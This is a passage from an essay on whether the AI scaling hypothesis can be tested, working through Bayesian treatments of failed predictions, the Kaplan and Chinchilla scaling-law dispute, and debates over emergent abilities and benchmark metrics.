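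Arguments about scaling are closer to Marx's case than to Newton's. There are nearly always sceptics who think larger models have stopped gaining useful abilities, and they expect failed tests. A defender of scaling who compares a failed test to the anomaly in the moon's motion would have to show that the failure surprised the sceptics as well.

The moon example also shows a weakness in Strevens's formula, which gives 0.78 for Newton's theory where Dorling's full calculation gives 0.897. The formula assumes that the anomaly changes the theory's probability only by showing that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. This holds when the anomaly is equally probable on the rival theories and on the theory with a false auxiliary, but here the two probabilities are 0.0206 and 0.05. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the assumption is much stronger than it looks.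 Gershman notes that Strevens had already accepted that the formula fails when the data bear on the theory in some further way, and adds that such cases are probably rare. The best-known example in the literature is one of them, so writing out all four rows of the table seems safer than relying on the formula.

A failed prediction can even raise a theory's probability, because a near miss may be harder to explain under rival theories than under the theory that made the prediction. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. According to Dorling, the effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could find a mistake in the calculation. Physicists still counted the experiment in the idea's favour, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect an effect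 of that size. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

### Four failures and their excuses

Suppose the new model does worse than expected on four tests instead of one. How much this counts against the scaling hypothesis depends on how many separate things must have gone wrong if the hypothesis is true.

In one version, each test has its own possible fault. The first may have errors in its answer key, the second may reject correct answers in an unusual format, the old model may have seen the third in training, and a confusing prompt may have spoiled the fourth. The four auxiliary assumptions, that each test is sound, are independent and start at a probability of 0.6. If the theory is true, a bad score requires a faulty test, so its probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the theory is false, the probability is 0.5. Each failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4,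 and four failures lower the odds on the theory from 4 to 4 × 0.4⁴, or about 0.10.

In the other version, all four tests depend on the same auxiliary assumption, for example that the length limit gave the model enough room to reason. Four failures multiply every row of the earlier table by 0.5 four times, except the first row, which is impossible. This common factor cancels, so the theory is as probable after four failures as it was after one.

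| Failures so far | Theory, if each needs a separate excuse | Theory, if one excuse covers all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

So we should count independent excuses rather than failures. If two faults explained all four failures, the theory's probability would be 0.39, the same as after two failures with separate excuses. A sceptic with four failed tasks that each need a separate excuse may therefore have a stronger case than one with forty that were all spoiled by the same length limit.

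A long run of failures can restore confidence in the theory if it looks like the work of a single fault. In the table, a faulty test gives a bad score only half the time. Suppose instead that it always does, while a false theory with a sound test still gives a bad score half the time. One failure then lowers the theory's probability from 0.80 to 0.70, but after four failures it is back up to 0.79. This is because a false theory with sound tests would produce four bad scores in a row only one time in sixteen, which makes a fault the more likely explanation.

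Defenders have an incentive to describe several excuses as one. "Poor elicitation", for example, may refer to a short time limit on one test, a missing tool on another and a badly worded prompt on a third. If the failures do have a single cause, removing it should raise all the scores. If the testers lift the length limit and only one of the four scores improves, the other three failures need their own excuses.

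The same reasoning applies to sceptics when models succeed. If a sceptic explains four surprising successes by four unrelated leaks of test answers into the training data, each leak must have been likely enough on its own. A single leaked collection containing all four tests would be a much better explanation, because it requires only one leak.

### Failures and successes that someone went looking for

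So far the tests were chosen before anyone knew the results. Critics of a new model often work the other way round: they try many tasks and publish the ones it gets wrong. Suppose that the theory is a claim about a tendency, and that even if it is true the model will fail 5% of tasks. If the failures are independent, the probability that someone who tries 100 tasks finds at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

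If the theory is false and the model fails half of all tasks, a critic who searches for a failure is practically certain to find one. The likelihood ratio for "there is a task it fails" is therefore about 0.994, which lowers the theory's probability only from 0.8 to 0.799. If the critic had named one task in advance and the model had failed it, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the probability would have dropped to 0.29, even if the wrong answer were word for word the same. If the theory is true and the model fails only 5% of tasks, 14 tries are enough to make finding a failure more likely than not.

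The search would have been very informative if the critic had reported all of it. The theory predicts five failures in 100 tasks, and fifty would be almost impossible if it were true. A reader who sees only the failures cannot tell which of these results the critic got.

Strict universal claims get no such protection, since one genuine failure refutes them however long somebody searched for it.

The arithmetic is the same for successes. If a model solves only 5% of hard problems, as a sceptic might hold, a developer that tries 100 of them has a 0.994 chance of solving at least one, and can announce it. That solution refutes the claim that no model would ever solve such a problem, and it may be valuable in itself. But getting at least one solution is nearly as probable if the model solves 5% of the problems as if it solves half, so it is almost no evidence of how reliable the model is. A developer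 that runs 20 benchmarks and advertises the best result provides similarly weak evidence.

Selection also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose critics collect tasks the old model failed, and the new model then passes most of them. This result overstates progress, because some of the old failures were bad luck and the old model might pass those tasks on a second attempt. A fair comparison would run both models afresh on the same tasks. Critics who replace every solved task with a new unsolved one make the opposite mistake and understate progress, because their list never gets shorter even if each new task takes longer to find.

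### Where the numbers come from

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics and the best-known critic of Dorling's method, calls it a homework problem in which one starts with a verdict scientists reached and finds starting probabilities that produce it. If one swaps the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary, the blame falls on the theory under the same theorem. Mayo also doubts that anyone was entitled to give Newton's theory a probability of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody had thought of yet.

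Prout's idea about atomic weights shows how much can depend on the choice of starting probability. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach gave the idea a starting probability of 0.9, and gave 0.6 to the assumption that chemists' measurements were accurate enough. The measurements that conflicted with Prout's idea then lowered its probability only to 0.878, while the accuracy assumption fell to 0.073. *The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical, so 0.9 describes Prout's English supporters at best. Starting Prout's idea at 0.7 instead, Howson and Urbach got 0.65 for the idea and 0.21 for the assumption. The assumption still loses more probability, but Prout's idea no longer looks close to certain.

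People who disagree about the starting probability can still agree about the strength of a piece of evidence. In the scheduling example, a firm believer in scaling might start at 0.99 and a sceptic at 0.2. One failure multiplies each person's odds by 0.4, which lowers the believer to 0.975 and the sceptic to 0.09. The 0.4 depends on how far they trust the test, but they can settle that by examining the test, whereas no quick experiment will settle their disagreement about scaling.

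Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, goes further and argues that scientists should test the auxiliary separately, whatever their opinion of the main theory. They can blame the auxiliary only if the claim that it is at fault has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Arthur Eddington already believed in Einstein's theory when he blamed a distorted mirror for the stray result of the 1919 eclipse. By Mayo's account, his belief only made opponents more suspicious, and the argument depended on an analysis of the data that implicated the mirror. On this view, Dorling goes too far in giving the assumption about tidal friction a probability of 0.003. The anomaly alone gave astronomers a reason not to blame Newton's theory yet, but they needed separate evidence about the tides before they could blame friction.

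Mayo is right that a calculation cannot replace the check. The scheduling table supports this, since a check moves the theory's probability either to 0 or back to 0.8. The calculation is still useful when the check has not been done or would be too expensive, because people then have to decide how worried to be without its result.

The probability of the evidence if the theory is false is harder to estimate, because "the theory is false" covers every alternative, known and unknown. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, called this probability "utterly intractable", because knowing it would require predicting the future history of science. The worked example used an assumed value of 0.5. If the value were 0.9, four failures with separate excuses would lower the theory's probability to 0.01 instead of 0.09. If it were 0.2, the theory's probability would stay at 0.8, because the failures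 would be equally likely whether the theory was true or false.

Salmon's solution was to compare two definite theories and leave the unknown ones aside. For scaling, one could compare the forecast that the next model will pass 70% of a set of tasks with the forecast that it will do no better than the last model's 40%. Each forecast gives a probability for every possible score. The result would favour one forecast over the other, though both could still be wrong.

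A vague theory causes the same trouble. "Models gain useful abilities as loss falls" does not specify how likely a particular model is to fail at scheduling, so the zero in the table's first row came from the strict version, not the one most people defend. If the theory allows failure 5% of the time even when the test is sound, four failures with separate excuses leave its probability at 0.15. If its defenders will not say how often they expect models to fail, nobody can calculate how much a failure counts against it or a success counts for it.

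## Testing the claim that loss falls with compute

Of the four scaling claims, the loss-scaling claim is the most precise. Researchers usually write it as a formula:

L = E + A/Cᵃ

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. A/Cᵃ is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers measure loss per token (a word or piece of a word), usually in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

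### Why the curve bends

Suppose E is 1.7, the reducible loss starts at 1.0, and a is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The last column of the table gives the forecast from a pure power law, without E, fitted to the first two losses.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Forecast without E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.700 | |
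| 10 | 0.891 | 2.591 | |
| 100 | 0.794 | 2.494 | 2.487 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 2.408 | 2.387 |
| 100,000 | 0.562 | 2.262 | 2.198 |

A pure power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, where equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by equal factors. The reducible loss in the table follows such a line exactly. The total loss also includes E, which stays at 1.7 while the reducible loss shrinks, so its curve flattens even when the law holds perfectly. The first tenfold increase in compute cuts the total loss by 4.0%, and the sixth cuts it by only 2.7%.

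Small departures from the law are hard to detect. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In the example, compute has to grow a thousandfold before the curve departs from the straight line by that much. If the exponent dropped from 0.05 to 0.04 after the first model, the second model's loss would be 2.61 instead of 2.59, also a difference of 0.02. If progress stopped completely, the second model's loss would be 2.70, and the gap would be more than five times the variation between seeds. One larger model can therefore rule out a complete stop, but detecting a one-fifth drop in the exponent takes several models over a wide range of compute.

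### Two recipes for spending compute

Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and concluded that most of any new compute should go into model size. In their fit, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. This result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

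Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no E, though they knew that the trend had to level off somewhere. Under their recipe the amount of text grows slowly, so the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that amount of text allows, and the formula must fail. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, but warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3, whose loss stayed close to the line, used about a third of that compute.

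Two years later a team at DeepMind reached a different recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that separates model size from data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited training. If a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, both terms shrink as powers of C, and the formula reduces to the simpler one above. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

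Hoffmann and colleagues tested their new recipe using the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. According to the recipe, a model a quarter of the size trained on about four times as much text would do better. They trained one, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of text, and also did better on most tasks. They cautioned that because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. They also had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

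### Where the difference came from

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model, regardless of how long the run was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They rebuilt Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time. Kaplan's raw exponent for model size was 0.88, which his team had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for a poor choice of batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. On one of their two datasets, Porian and colleagues got these exponents:

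| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune batch size and other settings for each model | 0.50 |

The last layer accounts for a larger share of compute in small models than in large ones, so leaving it out of the count distorted the trend. The warmup was so long that small models needed extra text to complete it. The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference, and the final set-up reached their exponent of 0.5 without it.

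Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to explain much of the discrepancy. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up much of a small model. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was true, simulated results for models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and left out the embedding parameters. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the Kaplan team's 0.73. When they trained five tiny models as a check, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

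Chinchilla's numbers also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph, refitted the formula and got an E of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The original confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow and would have required about 600,000 training runs. The Chinchilla team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The original numbers implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected numbers imply about 20, which makes the recipe more credible.

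### Which part the revision refuted

Kaplan's fitted numbers were wrong, and his recipe did not give the lowest loss for a given training budget. The claim that loss falls with compute survived. Everyone in the dispute assumed some power law, and the corrected experiments fitted one better. When Porian and colleagues tuned their models well, a power law with an irreducible term described the losses. They then trained a further model with about three times the compute of the largest budget in their fit, and its loss of 2.943 was in line with the power law's forecast, though three times is a short distance to extrapolate.

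In Lakatos's terms, researchers kept the hard core of the scaling hypothesis and changed its protective belt. The change was progressive because it led to a new prediction, that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would outperform Gopher, and DeepMind confirmed this by training such a model.

Porian and colleagues found that only their well-tuned series extrapolated well, and they suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning. That is useful advice for engineers, but it could make the claim untestable, because a defender who treats a smooth curve as evidence of good tuning can blame every bend on bad tuning. Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by choosing a tuning procedure beforehand and applying it to every model, whatever the curve looks like.

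The dispute also suggests how the law could have seemed to fail. Most large models of 2020 and 2021 trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, 1.97 for Chinchilla, and 1.95 for an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens. If developers had kept enlarging their models without adding text, the loss would have levelled off at 1.95, above the formula's irreducible loss of 1.82. Sceptics could then have announced that scaling had ended, even though training on more text would have lowered the loss further.

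Some people treat even valid corrections to scaling laws as a sign that the laws have collapsed. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* responds to an article, widely shared on Chinese social media in 2026, that presented Kaplan's errors as a disaster for OpenAI. It also explains why developers later abandoned Chinchilla's ratio. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run once millions of people use it. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio to minimise loss for a given training budget, so a company that wants to minimise the combined cost of training and use has no reason to follow it.

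### Curves flexible enough to fit anything

Some researchers replace the single power law with several joined together. Caballero and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one break, and in the notation used above, it is:

L = E + A·C^(−a) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

The break is at compute d, and f sets how gradual it is. Well below d, the reducible loss falls with exponent a. Well above d, it falls with exponent a + c. If c equals −a, the second exponent is zero and the loss stays flat, so the formula can describe scaling that stops as well as scaling that continues. If c is below −a, the loss rises.

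The simple law has three constants to fit (E, A and a), and each break adds three more. A curve with three breaks therefore has twelve, and with enough breaks the formula can fit almost any set of results. Someone who says only that loss follows a broken scaling law has ruled out very little, because they can add another break after a plateau. Data from below a sharp break may also show no sign of it, and then no fitting method can predict it.

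Caballero and colleagues found that a few breaks are often enough and that their curves extrapolate quite accurately. This is a good defence if they fix the number of breaks and the constants before seeing the larger models. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, ran this kind of test. It fitted several formulas, including a broken law with one break, to 47 saved versions of models with up to 2 billion parameters. It then measured each formula's error in predicting the losses of 33 saved versions of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which were not used in the fitting.

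A close fit to known results is a poor guide to accuracy outside their range. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a new rival on Farseer, a large set of training runs. Both fitted almost perfectly, explaining 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation. Within the fitted range, the Chinchilla formula's average error was 0.77 and the rival's was 0.41. Far outside it, the errors rose to 2.46 and 2.32, and the rival lost most of its advantage. When the formulas were fitted to a reduced set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the range rose to 9.82, while the rival's was 1.57. The reliability of an extrapolation therefore depends on both the formula and the runs used to fit it.

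*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for extrapolating scaling laws give a single best curve, even though the extrapolations are inherently uncertain. A forecast with a range is less impressive but easier to test, because it specifies beforehand which losses would count as a miss.

### The argument from small exponents

In *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025), the computational scientist Peter Coveney and the physicist Sauro Succi accept that loss follows a power law but argue that it falls too slowly for scaling to make language models reliable enough for science. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling. Its error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the resources, which scientists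 already find demanding. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi call generous for language models, the same reduction takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute, it takes 10²⁰ times. They also describe scaling as "wall-free, for now" and consider the debate over whether it will hit a wall comparatively marginal.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies an exponent for total loss as if total loss could fall to zero. If E is 1.82, no amount of compute will take a loss of 2.0 down to 0.2. The reducible loss can fall tenfold, and it has a different exponent. Pearce and Song compared Kaplan's 0.057 for total loss with the 0.155 to 0.178 that Chinchilla's results imply for reducible loss, and traced the gap to the missing E, the uncounted embeddings and the small models. At those higher exponents, a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes between about 400,000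 and 3 million times the compute. That is still a great deal, but it is a tiny fraction of 10²⁰. Coveney and Succi write that DeepMind's later work conveys essentially the same message as Kaplan's, which is true of diminishing returns but not of their size. (The exponent of 0.05 in the example at the start of this section was also on the slow side. At 0.178, the first tenfold increase in compute would have lowered the loss from 2.70 to 2.36.)

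Loss also differs from the rate of mistakes. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that a model often does no harm by picking a slightly different next word, and that zero loss may not even be desirable. To draw conclusions about scientific reliability from loss, they need a further premise about how the two are related, which the exponent does not provide.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) replies indirectly by treating C as "logical compute", a count of the model's work that ignores how hardware and software carry it out. The resources needed in practice also depend on efficiency, so developers can keep making progress despite diminishing returns by improving efficiency. Such gains could plausibly offset a compute increase of thousands of times, and over many years perhaps millions, but not 10²⁰. Lu's reply therefore works much better with Chinchilla's exponents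 than with Kaplan's.

The remaining argument is that each further cut in loss takes far more compute than the last, which Kaplan and colleagues had also said. This is relevant to the sufficiency claim, because a method could work in principle and still need more compute than anyone can afford. It cannot count against the loss-scaling claim, because it assumes that claim is true.

### Limits of data and theory

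If model size and data have to grow together, developers may run out of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, over 700 times what Gopher used. Once the supply of new text stops growing, the data term in their formula stops shrinking, as in the example with 300 billion tokens. A shortage of text would not refute the claim that loss falls with compute if data grows too, but it might refute the stronger claim that loss will keep falling as companies spend more on compute. Anyone who defends the stronger claim while text is plentiful should not switch to the weaker one when text runs out.

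Data quality can also change the fitted numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a model-size exponent of 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 dataset and attributed the high figure to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek used some of the text more than once, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. The irreducible loss also depends on the text, because some kinds of writing are more predictable than others. A company can therefore lower its reported loss by switching to more predictable test text, without improving its model.

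A good theory of why the law holds would help predict where it should stop holding. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no such theory and that this made it hard to know when to trust their formulas. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the power law unclear, and splits the loss into components to find out which of them shrink as models grow. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, goes further and derives parts of the loss from a model's structure. A model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and Liu calculates that this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width. This theory is more open to refutation than a fitted curve, because it predicts that doubling the width should halve that part of the loss. A careful experiment that found otherwise would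 count against the theory even if the total loss kept falling smoothly.

### A plateau that would count

If the reducible loss stopped falling over a range of compute that researchers had named in advance, such as a thousandfold increase, that would be strong evidence against the loss-scaling claim. At the exponents implied by Chinchilla's results, the reducible loss should fall by about two-thirds or slightly more over that range. Even with an exponent of 0.05, it should fall by 29%, so a true plateau would be easy to tell from random variation.

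The researchers would have to increase model size and data together, draw fresh text from the same sources, tune every model by the same procedure and measure loss on the same unseen text. This is hard to do. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post about the practice of training models, stresses that much of the relevant knowledge is tacit. OpenAI's published loss record does not meet these conditions.

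Testers would also have to fix E, the irreducible loss, beforehand, using the smaller models. Otherwise a defender could explain any plateau by saying that the models had reached E. Even a small change in E matters, because at a total loss of 2.00 the reducible part is 0.31 if E is 1.69 but only 0.18 if E is 1.82. E cannot be higher than the lowest loss that any model has legitimately reached on the same text. If a series of models levelled off at 2.2 and a model trained by another method reached 2.0 on that text, 2.2 would not be the irreducible loss, and the loss-scaling claim would have failed for the first method.

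## Testing the claim that lower loss brings new abilities

AI companies pay for larger training runs because they expect more capable models, and lower loss alone would be worth little to them. The capability-scaling claim, that models gain useful and sometimes new abilities as loss falls, therefore matters more in practice than the power law for loss, but it is also much harder to test.

### Can anything refute it?

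Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute the claim in its usual form. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that loss falls as a power law of compute is falsifiable, because the loss could flatten out.
2. On its own, that claim is not very interesting. If lower loss had no connection with ability, few people would care whether the power law held.
3. What matters is whether new abilities emerge as loss falls. An emergent ability appears suddenly, and nobody can easily predict when.
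4. A theory that calls new abilities unpredictable does not specify which ones will appear or at what loss. It implies only that larger models may have new abilities, and no observation conflicts with that.
5. So the claim is not falsifiable in its present form.

The compression hypothesis connects loss to ability. A model can't have memorised text it has never seen, so it has to learn general patterns to predict such text well. Many researchers believe that the best patterns amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. Sutskever, for example, has said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. This is a reason to expect more ability from lower loss, but it can't be used to predict which ability will appear at which loss.

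Step 3 depends on a definition of emergence that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023), which requires new abilities to appear suddenly and unpredictably. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) had used a simpler definition, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this too broad because almost every human ability would count, including speech, which children take years to learn. But people can believe that lower loss brings new abilities without believing that those abilities must be sudden or unpredictable. They can test the claim by naming an ability that small models lack, stating the loss at which a model should have it, and checking whether it does.

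Step 4 also fails if the theory makes a prediction about many abilities taken together. Physicists cannot predict when a particular radium atom will decay, but they can predict what fraction of a gram of radium will decay in a century, and a measurement could prove that prediction wrong.

### Measuring the overall rise

To test whether ability rises overall, researchers need a measure that could also stay flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a reasonable candidate because its method does not assume that ability grows with time or compute. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

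Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of about 126 (range 121 to 130) and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162 (range 159 to 166). These ranges are far enough apart to establish a large rise over three years, but they are too wide to distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-4 Turbo, which scored about 128.

Forecasts of the index can fail. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a forecast that extrapolated the earlier rate would have been too low. Researchers can forecast individual benchmarks too. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a study that compared six methods. Some predict a score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict an overall measure of ability, such as the rating a model earns when people choose between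 its answers and a rival's, and derive the benchmark score from it. The researchers tested all six on 38 models whose scores they already knew.

Researchers can test the trend claim by plotting ability against release date. To test the capability-scaling claim, they could add a third model to the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. At the same rate, another model without reasoning training and with a loss of 0.85 should score about 146. Two models are a poor basis for a forecast, but this forecast could be shown to be false. If the new model scored 137, the same as GPT-4.5, the further fall in loss would have brought no measurable gain.

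So we can test whether abilities rise overall even if we can't predict particular ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure real cognitive abilities. If they're right, that is a problem for any claim about what AI can do, including the sceptics' claims.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 to support a proposal that AI companies agree on shared development limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and some reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit. The clearest is that GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal losses but scored 127 and 149.

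Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having almost the same pretraining loss. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 60% of the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's public scale. This is only a rough guide to size, because scores on Anthropic's version of the scale are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

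These figures refute the idea that a model's loss determines its ability, but Pachocki does not hold that view. In OpenAI's post he acknowledged that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He thinks a model gets its abilities from pretraining and that later training draws them out. If he is right, most of what o3 could do was latent in a pretrained model no better at predicting text than GPT-4o.

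He may be right, but people could use this account to explain away almost any result. They could attribute every gain from reinforcement learning to a latent ability, and claim that every missing ability has yet to be elicited. A fairer test would give the same reinforcement learning to several pretrained models with different losses. If the models with lower loss ended up more capable, pretraining would have contributed something that reinforcement learning could not easily replace. If they all ended up equally capable, it would be hard to argue that lower loss had brought new abilities.

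Comparing models from different companies might also help test the claim. Zvi quotes Microsoft's report that its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model were much less capable than the other after the same post-training, loss and post-training together would not be enough to predict ability.

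### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The dispute about emergence began when Wei and colleagues plotted the scores of models of increasing size, including Google's LaMDA models, on tasks such as judging logical arguments, understanding sports and interpreting figures of speech. Small models showed little sign of these abilities, but on each task, scores rose steeply once models reached a certain size. Nobody looking only at the small models would have expected the rise.

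Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the way researchers score a task can produce such jumps. Researchers had scored arithmetic in the GPT family of models by accuracy, which gives a model no credit unless the whole answer is right. If the correct answer is 6,278, a model that writes 6,378 gets the same zero as one that writes 12. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored the answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to change to correct an answer, the sudden jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in vision models by choosing a suitable metric.

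Suppose, for example, that a task has ten steps, and that each model in a series is trained with ten times the compute of the one before and is ten percentage points more accurate on a single step. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
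|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the first model would probably solve none and the second none or one. The fifth would solve about 35, and a model with 99% accuracy per step would solve about 90. A forecaster who saw only the complete solutions of the first three models would have little reason to expect this, but one who saw their accuracy per step could extend the trend from 50, 60 and 70% to 90% and predict the 35 solutions. With 10,000 tasks instead of 100, the first two models would solve about 10 and 60, so the improvement would be visible from the start.

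The jump is real for anyone who needs all ten steps to be right, but it doesn't show that anything inside the models changed suddenly. The curve would be less steep if mistakes tended to occur together, because a model with low accuracy on each step would get all ten right more often.

The table also suggests how ability can rise while loss stays the same. If a model with 80% accuracy per step learned to find and correct half its mistakes, its accuracy would rise to 90% and it would solve 35 tasks instead of 11. Reinforcement learning could teach it this without changing its pretraining loss, which may partly explain why o3 did so much better than GPT-4o.

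Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that Schaeffer and colleagues did not disprove every reported case of emergence. They recommend that researchers use several metrics and register their predictions beforehand. They present the problem of metrics as a further criticism of the scaling hypothesis, but it also weakens their own argument, because an ability that improves smoothly on a suitable metric is predictable. But such a metric may be hard to find in advance. Researchers can easily count the wrong digits in a sum, but nobody knows how to count the steps a model still lacks before it can prove an important new theorem.

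### Predictable on 39% of tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined graphs for 46 tasks to see how often performance follows a predictable pattern as loss falls. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as exponentiating the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified. They classed the other 28 as trendless (nine), noisy (seven), non-monotonic, meaning the scores changed direction (six), inverse, meaning the scores got worse (four), and breakthrough, meaning the scores rose suddenly (two).

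Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws?*, objected that Lourie and colleagues had sorted the graphs by eye, with no numerical rule for how closely a graph had to follow the line. Robertson gave the same graphs to OpenAI's o3 with three prompts. One was strict, and the other two were looser and closer to the published definition. Robertson ran one of the looser prompts twice. The table shows how many tasks o3 called predictable.

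| Pattern according to Lourie and colleagues | Tasks | Strict prompt | Looser prompt, first run | Same prompt, second run | Other looser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 18 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Noisy | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Non-monotonic | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Breakthrough | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inverse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trendless | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 23 |

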